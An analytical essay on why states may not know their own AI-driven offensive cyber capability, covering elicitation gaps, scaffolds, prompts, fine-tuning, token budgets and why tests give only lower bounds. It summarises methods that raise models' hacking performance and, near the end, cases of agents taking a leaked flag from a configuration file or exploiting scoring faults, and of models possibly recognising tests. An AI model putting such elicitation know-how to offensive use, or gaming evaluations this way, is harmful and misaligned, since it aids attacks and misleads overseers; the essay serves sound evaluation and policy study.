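# Why states may not know their own AI capability for offensive cyber operations, and what follows for deterrence and use

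## What it means for a state not to know its own cyber capability

A state's offensive cyber capability is its ability to break into others' computer networks and steal, alter or destroy what it finds there. For decades, people looked for weaknesses in those networks, wrote the software to exploit them and steered each operation day to day. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of this work. A government with access to a powerful AI model may therefore hold a large part of its offensive capability without knowing how large that part is. Its tests show what one team achieved with the model on a practice network, but those results may not carry over to a foreign network with people defending it. This uncertainty matters for deterrence, because a government that threatens to retaliate should have some idea whether the retaliation would work. It also affects the decision to launch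 an operation at all.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. Its developer trains it rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure runs through enormous quantities of text and adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, paid mostly by private companies. It also notes that some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Developers and governments find out what a model can do largely by giving it tasks.

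A model by itself only answers prompts. To carry out a job, it needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan, run commands, keep notes and try again. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold and tools to act over many steps. How far an agent gets with a task depends partly on its test-time compute, the amount of computing it may use on that task. Engineers usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

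A model's cyber capability can depend heavily on its scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model and a target program that contained nine planted flaws, along with harmless code meant to trigger false alarms. With the full pipeline, including search rules and starting inputs that people had prepared, the system found all nine. With those aids switched off, the same model produced no input that crashed the same program through any of the nine flaws. The two runs used different scoring rules, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference, and the paper offers the result as a case study rather than an estimate of capability. A larger model might also need less help. Still, a government that believes it has tested "the model" has tested it with one particular scaffold, and another team with the same model file may have a rather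 different capability.

### The stages of an offensive operation

Operators begin with reconnaissance, in which they choose a target and look for a weakness in its software, suppliers or staff. They use that weakness to gain access, typically to one machine of little value. They then move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions, while trying to keep their access and avoid the people who watch for intruders. They carry out the purpose of the operation only after these steps.

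That purpose is usually either to take confidential information or to disrupt or destroy, a distinction Joseph Nye (2017) draws in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*. Theft is far more common. Nye's destructive cases include Stuxnet, the malicious program that led to the destruction of more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and the December 2015 attack that cut power to some 225,000 users of the Ukrainian grid for three to six hours. The early stages of spying and sabotage can look alike, so a defender who discovers hostile code may be unable to tell which it is for.

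States use more than software in offensive cyber operations. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes large teams, and networks of machines for launching and directing attacks, which a government can deny owning. An AI model can do some of the work, but it doesn't supply the teams or the machines.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an act by making them believe it would leave them worse off. In Schaub's (2009) description, the adversary compares the expected value of defying a demand with that of complying. A deterrent threat succeeds if it makes the expected value of defiance lower than that of compliance.

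Deterrence by punishment works by threatening to harm a state if it defies a demand. For example, a government might warn its neighbour that it will stop the neighbour's railways if the neighbour crosses the border. For the threat to work, the neighbour has to believe that the government can stop the railways and that it would.

Deterrence by denial instead lowers the benefits of attacking. The neighbour expects to gain little from an attack because the defences will hold, or because whatever it breaks will be running again by the evening. Defending against nuclear weapons was so difficult that nuclear strategists came to think of deterrence mainly as punishment. Nye recounts that denial regained importance in cyberspace, partly because a victim may not know whom to punish.

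AI models affect both attack and defence, since a model that finds flaws in a rival's software can also find flaws in the state's own, so that the state can fix them. A state may therefore be unsure how well its defences would hold, as well as how well its attacks would work. A government can also respond to a cyberattack with sanctions or conventional force, so doubt about its cyber capability need not extend to its whole deterrent.

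### Measured, attainable and usable capability

"What the model can do" may refer to any of three quantities. An invented case pulls them apart.

Suppose the cyber command of a state called Arland wants to know whether an AI agent could halt freight trains in a neighbouring country. It builds a cyber range, a simulated network of twenty machines for practising attacks. It gives the model an ordinary scaffold and a fixed allowance of tokens. The agent takes control of the railway server in twelve of forty attempts. Arland's *measured capability*, meaning how the system performed in that test, is therefore 30 per cent.

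Now suppose that the best possible team, using the same model on the same range but with ten times the tokens and a scaffold that keeps better notes, would have succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts. The *attainable capability* is then 85 per cent. Researchers call the work of getting such performance out of a trained model elicitation, and the 55-point difference between the two figures is the elicitation gap. Arland's command cannot see this gap because it has only the 30 per cent figure.

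The neighbour's real network has equipment that the range lacked and a night shift that watches for intruders. Arland has six trained operators and the old scaffold. If the order came this month, they would have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the trains. This is Arland's *usable capability*, meaning what its own operators could achieve with the system against a chosen target at a given time. Against a badly run port in the same country, the same six might have a 60 per cent chance, twice their score on the range.

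Attainable capability is at least what the system did in a fair test, provided the result wasn't luck and the model hadn't seen the answers in training, because the test shows that the system can do it. Usable capability can be higher or lower than the test score, and it varies with the target and over time. Arland's usable capability against the railway this month differs from its capability against the port, and from its capability against the railway next year, after the neighbour has replaced its servers and Arland has trained more people.

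Similar gaps appear outside this story. Bengio and colleagues mention that outside parties using scaffolding have reportedly drawn greater cyber capabilities from some models than pre-deployment tests had found. Tests can also overstate capability, since a model that can attack software whose source code it can read does not reliably succeed when the code is hidden. They also cite a company's November 2025 report that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in at critical decisions. This appears to be the campaign that Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from spring 2026, attributes to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who targeted about thirty organisations and got into only a handful. The share of the work that can be automated is thus a poor guide to the share of targets that will be breached, though the campaign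 used fairly unsophisticated tools and models have improved since.

Some of this doubt predates AI. Nye observed in 2017 that cyberattackers cannot be certain when an attack's effects will occur, how long they will last or how far they will spread. The target may have repaired the flaw, the attackers may misunderstand the layout of the network, and a test range may not fully reproduce it. AI adds the elicitation gap. The people who wrote conventional attack software at least knew what they had put in it.

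### Self-uncertainty

Self-uncertainty is a state's doubt about its own usable capability. The definition uses usable capability because that is what a minister acts on. A perfect score on a cyber range would not remove this doubt. Attainable capability still matters to the minister because it shows how much a better team might add.

Not knowing one's success rate differs from ordinary risk. If Arland knows from long experience that it succeeds three times in ten against a certain type of target, and each attack is independent of the others, the chance that ten attacks all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Arland might instead think that a success rate of 5 per cent and one of 55 per cent are equally likely, depending on whether its scaffold copes with the neighbour's defences. A single attack would still have a 30 per cent chance of success, but the chance that all ten fail would be ½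 × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.45¹⁰, or about 30 per cent. A government that relies on having many targets in reserve could therefore badly overestimate how safe that makes it.

A state's uncertainty about its own capability is different from doubt about a rival's. Before the Second World War, the British feared that German bombers would wipe out London at the start of the war, an example Nye takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. They were wrong about what Germany could do, and better intelligence on Germany would in principle have corrected the mistake. Arland, by contrast, is unsure what it could do itself. Spying on a target's defences would reduce some of this uncertainty, because Arland's usable capability depends on them. But it would not show Arland how much more its own model could do with a better scaffold.

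Secrecy is different from not knowing. A state that conceals its capability knows something and withholds it, often for good reason, because a rival that learns of a flaw in its own software can repair it. Concealment also has a drawback, since greater openness about offensive capabilities might strengthen deterrence, as Nye suggests. A state that is unsure of its capability cannot choose between concealing and revealing it. It can publish its test scores or boast, but it cannot disclose a usable capability that it has not established. Secrecy can also create uncertainty inside a government. An agency may keep its test results from the officials who draft the threats, leaving those officials more uncertain than the agency.

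Lastly, a government may doubt its own resolve, which is different from doubting its capability. Glenn Snyder, one of the classic theorists of deterrence, treated a deterrer's apparent capability and apparent intention as separate things that an adversary weighs. A president may be sure that a cyber operation would black out a city but unsure whether she would ever order it. She is not self-uncertain in the sense meant here, which describes a president who is willing to give the order but doesn't know whether the operation would work. A rival may see little difference between the two, since either might hesitate.

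### When a model counts as a state's own

Governments did not build most of the models in question, so it is not obvious what makes a capability theirs. In judging what a state knows about its own capability, a model counts as the state's own to the extent that the state decides how to test it and can rely on running the same model later in an operation. Law, contracts and possession of the model give states very different degrees of this control.

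Jurisdiction over an AI company gives a government little knowledge of what the company's models can do. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and gave access to about fifty partner organisations. According to Just Security, the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk the month before, and the president had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Several agencies tested the model's defensive uses anyway, and the White House was reportedly considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. A government in this position can legislate and try to keep the model from others, but until it has access it learns only what the company chooses to show. Its allies are worse off. European governments had little access to Mythos and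 were asking why a private American firm should make decisions that affected their national security.

Under a *licence*, a state pays to use a model that stays on the company's servers. The state can write its own scaffold and run its own tests, but the company sets the limits on use, may see the traffic, and can alter the model between the test and the operation. Developers also run filters that block requests resembling attacks, so unless the contract lifts them, the state's tests measure the model and the filters together. The company can also end access. Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious software that relies on an outside AI service is easy to disrupt, because the provider can suspend the account it uses. A state that planned its retaliation around a licensed model could be cut off in the same way.

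*Downloaded weights* let a state use a model without involving the company that developed it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run them offline, where the developer can't see how they are used. A state with the weights can test the model for as long as its chips and staff allow, train it further on its own data and keep one version unchanged for years. But the intended target can download the same weights and prepare for the model's use. The most capable model may also be unavailable for download, as Mythos was.

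Where the best models are private, a *government-run copy* comes closest to giving a state full control. The company delivers the weights, and officials run them on government machines, if necessary on a secret network beside a replica of a real target. They can try operations that they would never let a supplier watch. But the contract may forbid further training or certain uses, and having the weights does not give officials the developer's experience in getting the most out of them. Unless the contract provides for updates, the copy also falls behind as the developer improves the original.

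## How a model's cyber capability rises after release

A model's results on hacking tasks can keep improving long after its developer finishes training it, because people learn to write better prompts for it, build better scaffolds, connect better tools or train it further. A state that relies on the score from a single test is therefore relying partly on how much its testers knew about the model at the time.

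### Two early underestimates

In 2024 researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors, programming mistakes that can let an attacker crash or take over a program. The models did badly, and Meta's team thought current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Within months Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, ran the tests again with a scaffold called Project Naptime. The top score rose from 5 to 100 per cent on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 24 to 76 per cent on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

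In Meta's test, the model received a source file and had to reply with only an input that would break the program, without reasoning first. Naptime let it reason at length, look up parts of the code, run short scripts and watch the program in a debugger, a tool that pauses running software to show what is happening inside. When a guess failed, the model received the result and could adjust, for up to 16 steps.

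The gain on the buffer overflow tests is more solid than the gain to 76 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 100 per cent on the buffer overflow tests with ten attempts at each, and 71 per cent with one. With Meta's original prompt it scored only 12 per cent even with ten attempts, so the extra attempts explain little of the rise. The 76 per cent took twenty attempts, and GPT-4 Turbo's own original score was 16 per cent, not 24. With twenty attempts and a better crash detector, but without Naptime, it already reached 42 per cent. Glazunov and Brand also found that some test programs had an easy, unintended flaw. Once they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32 per cent without Naptime and 55 per cent with it. That is still a large gain for an unchanged model, but much less than a tripling.

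The other well-known case concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges written for high school students, in which the player breaks into a program or file to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 (95 per cent) with AI agents, and 92 per cent using GPT-4o alone. Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the same group, Palisade Research, later put the effort at five weeks in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

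The usual comparison here, 40 to 92 per cent, also mixes two models, and the older figure includes tasks that had become unsolvable. With a scaffold close to the original one, GPT-4o solved 30 per cent of the 85 usable tasks in one attempt and 50 per cent in ten. The 92 per cent took only five attempts per task, so comparing it with the 50 per cent is fair and perhaps slightly favours the old scaffold. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which Turtayev and colleagues investigated but could not settle. Much of their improvement came from removing limits in the old scaffold, which cut off each program's output after 500 characters and stopped the agent after ten actions, sometimes when it had found the flag but not yet submitted it.

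### Prompts

Changing the prompt costs almost nothing, and anyone who can send text to the model can do it. It helps because the model has to infer the user's aim from the prompt. In the buffer overflow tests, Glazunov and Brand, like Meta, did not at first mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 26 per cent with twenty attempts. When they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw, the score rose to 72 per cent.

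A prompt can also change how the model approaches a task. Turtayev and colleagues got their biggest improvement from ReAct, a technique in which the model writes down a thought before each action. With ReAct, the model solved 83 per cent of the tasks, and adding a planning step and more turns raised this to 95 per cent.

Newer agents may have less to gain from this sort of help. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, with GPT-5 on 104 web-hacking tasks. Neither of the two sets of security instructions they tried beat Codex's default prompt. Developers may have already built in much of what users once had to spell out.

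### Scaffolds

A different scaffold changes what information the model gets at each step, what it retains and when it starts again. This matters in long tasks, where a model can lose track of its plan or repeat a failed command. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a scaffold in which a planner keeps the overall plan and a new executor carries out each job, so confusion from a failed job doesn't carry over to the next. Building a scaffold takes programmers and time, but it doesn't require access to the weights. The *Cochise* scaffold has only 630 lines of code, while the core code of three rival systems runs from about 1,800 to 9,100.

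To isolate the effect of the scaffold, Dhakal and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, in three general coding agents, allowing each up to $0.75 per task. In two runs through the 104 tasks, Codex solved 70 each time, OpenCode 57 and 54, and Pi 58 and 46. Codex's runs cost more than twice as much as the others', so its advantage may partly reflect extra computing. Between them, the two Codex runs solved 81 different tasks, so running the same agent again added 11, nearly as many as the 12-task gap between Codex and the best run by another agent.

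A second comparison, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), found a wider spread. It tested one model in five scaffolds on 33 tasks from Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges. The weakest scaffold solved seven tasks and the two best solved fifteen each. Four of the scaffolds working at once and sharing their findings on a common board solved nineteen, and this cost about as much as running the more expensive of the two best scaffolds. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model and says that state and police bodies in Europe use it. They chose a model of middling ability because a leading one would have narrowed the differences between scaffolds. The weakest scaffold also had a spending cap of $10 per task, which may have lowered its score.

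### Tools

A model produces text, and tools turn that text into actions and return the results. With a Python interpreter, for example, a model can calculate a number that it might otherwise guess. Many security tools are free, so the main cost is fitting them to the model. Turtayev and colleagues found that having the tools mattered less than being able to operate them reliably. Their score fell from 95 to 91 per cent when they removed the extra software packages they had installed. It fell further, to 85, when they removed a feature that made the model write its commands in a form the computer could run.

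No particular tool seems indispensable. *EnIGMA*, an agent with specially built interactive tools, had achieved the best results yet on three hacking benchmarks, solving 72 of the 100 tasks in one of them, InterCode-CTF. Turtayev and colleagues then beat that score without interactive tools.

Weak models may gain little from tools of any kind. In the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19 per cent in twenty attempts with the original prompt and 21 per cent with all of Naptime. Glazunov and Brand attribute this to the need to chain several tool calls together, which smaller models struggle to do reliably. A state can therefore learn little from its old results with a weak model about what the same tools would add to a stronger one.

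### Fine-tuning and self-training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the work the user wants it to do. This makes the model more likely to produce similar sequences of actions. In self-training, the model produces the examples itself. It attempts practice tasks, an automatic check picks out the successes, and the user trains it on those. Hacking suits this method because success is usually easy to check.

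In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download, on 33 successful runs from InterCode-CTF practice tasks. After five passes through these runs, the model did better on tasks it had not practised. After ten passes, it solved more practice tasks at the first attempt, but its solutions became less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

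To train a released model further, a state needs the weights, or a supplier willing to do the training, as well as chips and a stock of realistic practice tasks. Training can also tie a model to the scaffold it trained with. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites work in which agents trained under a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed. One modest model and 33 runs on high school puzzles are thin evidence for what a state could gain by training a current model on, for example, records of its own operations.

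### Gains on a small budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found elicitation could improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training, though that figure isn't specific to hacking.

Wei and colleagues measured how much a hacking agent could improve with eight hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and no help from experts or stronger models. The computing cost less than $36. They tested five methods separately: repeating the task, allowing more steps per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, self-training, and having the model redesign its own scaffold. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks held back for testing, the original agent succeeded 58 per cent of the time at its first attempt. The best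 methods raised this to above 80 per cent, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent. Rewriting the prompt worked best. The model read the record of its last failure and adjusted its own instructions, which took only one extra step of computing per attempt.

The comparison is between one attempt and several, but an attacker can try again only if the target allows it. Someone studying a copy of a program at home can restart as often as they like, while a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues counted only first attempts for such targets. Self-training and redesigning the scaffold can still help because they happen before the operation, but they need more computing than the study's $36 budget comfortably allowed. A state could spend far more, so the study probably understates what preparation could add for a state. Its headline gain is too high for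 a live target that allows only one try.

### Crowdsourced contests

Petrov and Volkov also invited outsiders to get the best performance they could from AI. In March 2025 they ran an AI track at a 48-hour hacking contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Most of the 403 registered teams were human. Petrov and Volkov had chosen the difficulty after trials with Palisade's own agent, and they expected AI to solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, while Palisade's older agent solved 14.

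One of the top teams had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and another had spent 17, much of it adjusting prompts. Palisade's second entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a suitable prompt, did equally well. Because each team entered a complete agent, the contest can't separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of a better model. But specialists in elicitation badly underestimated AI agents on challenges they had calibrated themselves.

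In a larger contest the same month, with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams, the best AI agent solved 20 challenges and finished in about the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Their scaffold wasn't built to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A ministry that saw only those three scores might have concluded that the models could not do this kind of work.

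A state can use only part of this method. It can set public puzzles, but it can hardly give outsiders a replica of the network it plans to attack, and a rival can also read the published results. A contest also may not attract the best people. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that specialise in offensive AI, and none accepted, though another start-up volunteered.

### Whether scaffolds still matter

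Most of these gains came from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Some researchers now expect the scaffold to matter less and less, including Happe and Cito, who have seen simple scaffolds with better models replace complex ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, running in their 630-line scaffold, took over an entire practice network in three of five runs. Dhakal and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 raised Codex's score substantially without any hacking-specific additions.

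Ordinary programming tasks offer more data. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that run from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold. For the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, taken together, the range is 73.2 to 77.6. The stronger models' smaller room for improvement doesn't seem to explain all of this difference, because the best scaffold removed 30 per cent of the older model's failures and only 16 per cent of the newer ones'. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent downloadable models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, against 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. The scaffold had more effect on token use, and one model needed twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

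Other results point the opposite way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested a prediction, made in advance, that more capable models would be less sensitive to their scaffold. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants, not hacking. Of the Anthropic models, the strongest, Opus, was the most sensitive on GAIA's middle level of difficulty. The largest difference between scaffolds with the same model was 28 points, according to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold). That paper also describes a comparison of ten models in which more capable models gained less from the scaffold when repairing a reported fault, but more when the work was open-ended.

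The type of task may therefore explain much of the disagreement. A strong model needs little help with a short, well-defined job, but a break-in that runs through many machines is closer to open-ended work. Happe and Cito's pilot runs hint at this difference, because a scaffold even simpler than theirs got into the practice network but failed to advance through it. They treat that as an observation about one pairing of scaffold and model. The question remains open for leading models, the case that matters most to a cyber command, because neither of the two controlled hacking comparisons varied the scaffold on one.

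Average scores can also hide the effect that a state cares about. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the smallest scaffold solved two tasks that neither leading scaffold solved, although it solved fewer overall. Arland's cyber command wants to stop one railway, and of two scaffolds with the same average score, one might succeed against that railway's server while the other fails. The command also cannot safely rank models using a single scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of leading models reversed when the scaffold changed.

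A state with a leading model probably risks less by choosing an ordinary scaffold for routine tasks than it did in 2024. The risk looks larger for long operations and for states that depend on smaller models.

### Why the list of routes stays open

People keep finding new methods within each of the four broad routes. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, set out to vary settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, because earlier work on hacking agents had mostly not done so. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a contest-winning team that ran several different models at once, with another model passing hints between them. A model's contribution in that setup depends partly on the other models.

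Software can also search for new methods. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with little more than a command line and repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold in response to feedback. It reached 71.9 per cent on a well-known programming benchmark. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and better tools added 3.3, but the new prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. The finished scaffold also worked with models from four families, so a method found while working on one model can raise the capability of others that nobody was studying.

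Turtayev and colleagues tried a more elaborate technique that explored several lines of attack in parallel, and it did no better than their simpler agent. When a new method doesn't help, users can go back to the old one. Suppose the weights, the test and the computing budget stay the same, and let *A(t)* be the model's attainable capability, meaning the success rate of the best elicitation method known in year *t*. Every method known this year will still be known next year, so attainable capability can rise but not fall, and *A(t + 1)* is at least as high as *A(t)*.

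If Arland tests its model in January and someone publishes a better scaffold in June, Arland's elicitation gap widens although nothing has changed on its machines. Even a complete list of the methods Arland has tried would leave out those that nobody has thought of yet.

### Weights a state holds and models a company hosts

This argument depends on the weights staying the same, and a state can be sure of that only if it holds them. A state that holds the weights can try each new method on the same model it tested before. A rival that has downloaded the same weights can benefit from the same published methods.

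The best result the state can get from a hosted model may drop suddenly if the company replaces the model or tightens its filters. Happe and Cito report that providers are increasingly restricting access to prevent abuse. An update might just as easily make the model better at hacking, giving the state a capability it had not yet measured.

If a state switches to another supplier, what it has learned may no longer apply. Happe and Cito note that PentestGPT, a hacking agent built on an Anthropic product, currently runs only with Anthropic's models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* warns against assuming that a scaffold's benefits carry over from one family of models to another, even when the software runs with both. If the company withdrew Arland's model just before an operation, Arland would have to repeat much of its testing on the replacement, and might have to rebuild its scaffold first.

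## Why a test gives a lower bound, and when it does not

A cyber command learns more when its model succeeds at a task than when it fails. If Arland's agent takes over the railway server on the practice network, Arland knows that the agent can do so there, but if the agent fails, Arland knows only that this attempt failed. Researchers therefore usually treat a test score as a lower bound, meaning that the true capability is at least that high. This holds only if the successes are real, and a state that takes the lower bound for granted can overrate its model as easily as underrate it.

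### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test.
2. A failure shows only that one attempt failed, with one prompt, scaffold, set of tools and budget.
3. Nobody can try every combination of these, so an untried one may succeed where the others failed.

Successes therefore give a lower bound on attainable capability. If *p(e)* is the success rate with elicitation method *e*, attainable capability is at least *p(e)* for every method a tester has tried. Failures with those methods don't give an upper bound, because the tester would need to know *p(e)* for every possible method.

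The cost of the search rises quickly with the number of settings. Suppose Arland considers ten settings, such as the prompt and the list of tools, with three options for each. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, puts the average cost of a long hacking run at around $10. Thirty runs of each combination would cost nearly $18 million for a single task.

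Testers have made this point since at least 2023, when *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* described four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude and warned that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluation methods cannot establish upper bounds. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, reported in its *Model Evaluation* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate parts of an attack but did not carry out full multi-stage operations. The company noted that finding the model's upper limit might require other scaffolds.

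A perfect score is also only a lower bound, because the test may contain nothing hard enough to make the model fail. The co-founder of Armadin, a company that sells AI-run attack testing, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that its agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but AISI has also had trouble finding tasks that the newest models fail. A model may also score below its ability because it refuses the task or recognises that it is being tested.

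### What repeated failure can rule out

Enough failures do carry some information. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose Arland's agent fails 30 times out of 30. With a true rate of 10 per cent, that would happen about 4 per cent of the time, so Arland can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 10 per cent. With a true rate of 3 per cent, it would happen 40 per cent of the time, so Arland can't rule out 3 per cent.

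An agent with a 3 per cent success rate has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Arland's command might therefore tell its minister that the agent cannot break into the server when an operator with a few days and unlimited retries would very probably get in. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 per cent, Arland would need about 300 failures in a row. AISI has built a tool that ends a test early once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, because a single rare success "can be the whole point of the test".

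Even 300 failures would put an upper limit on the success rate only for the elicitation method that Arland used, because more runs reduce random error within a method but not error from the choice of method. More runs with Meta's original prompt would have given a more precise estimate of GPT-4 Turbo's low score on the buffer overflow tests, but that score would still have been no guide to what the same model could do with Project Naptime.

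### How much a larger budget adds

Researchers have measured test-time compute more carefully than any other part of elicitation, because they can vary it while keeping everything else the same. Until late 2025 it seemed to matter little in hacking tests. Many models got stuck early, and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular then ran models released before and during November 2025 with much larger allowances, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Software condensed the earlier part of each run so the model could continue beyond its normal memory limit.

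AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the tokens that testers typically allowed. AISI considered its samples large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. In a suite of about 70 tasks, 8 per cent would be only five or six.

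*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method more fully. The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The capability curve shows the share of runs that had succeeded by 1 million tokens, by 10 million and so on, so one set of long runs covers every smaller budget too. On 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, the curves for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. A curve counted as still rising if it gained at least one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar, but it means none of the ten curves showed a ceiling.

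A curve of this sort can't fall, because a run that has succeeded once counts as a success at every larger token budget. Its steepness is what matters, and this varies with the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Using more tokens can also fail to help in defensive work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the best agent on a test of investigating intrusions used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some weaker agents. The extra tokens often went to more searches after an agent had already missed the crucial evidence.

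AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, offers an explanation for the steady rise in hacking. An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, then fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though this varies a lot between tasks.

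A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Long tasks also most resemble the operations a state would want to carry out, so a small budget hides the results a cyber command most needs. Cost seldom justifies a small budget, since even at the 50-million-token limit, every run in AISI's March study cost less than $60.

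### Time horizons

AISI often sums up a model's results as an 80 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. To find it, AISI fits a curve of success against the human completion time assigned to each task and reads off where the curve crosses 80 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model worked on them. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

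AISI had capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that the cap made models look weaker than they were. The July study estimated that raising the budget to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon among the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million.

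The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the gap between generations widens as the budget grows. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60 per cent steeper would double them in just under three months, but this is only an illustration, because AISI fitted the 4.7-month figure to a longer period. A ministry that extrapolates from tests with small token budgets will probably underestimate next year's models by more than this year's.

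The exact horizons are less reliable than the direction of the effect. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours must come from extending the fitted curve past the last task. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with AISI's results from May, when Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens. The statistical penalty used in the July fit may have lowered the estimate, or the figure may describe the trend line rather than the best single model. AISI doesn't give the reason in its July post. The July figures are safer for comparing budgets than for combining with the May series.

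### When a score is too high

A test gives a lower bound only if the successes were genuine. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes two ways they may not be. A model may find the answer instead of working it out, for example in a walkthrough on the internet. In one case, agents found the flag for a Cybench challenge in a configuration file where CAISI had accidentally left it. A model may also exploit a fault in the automatic scoring to get the marks without doing the task.

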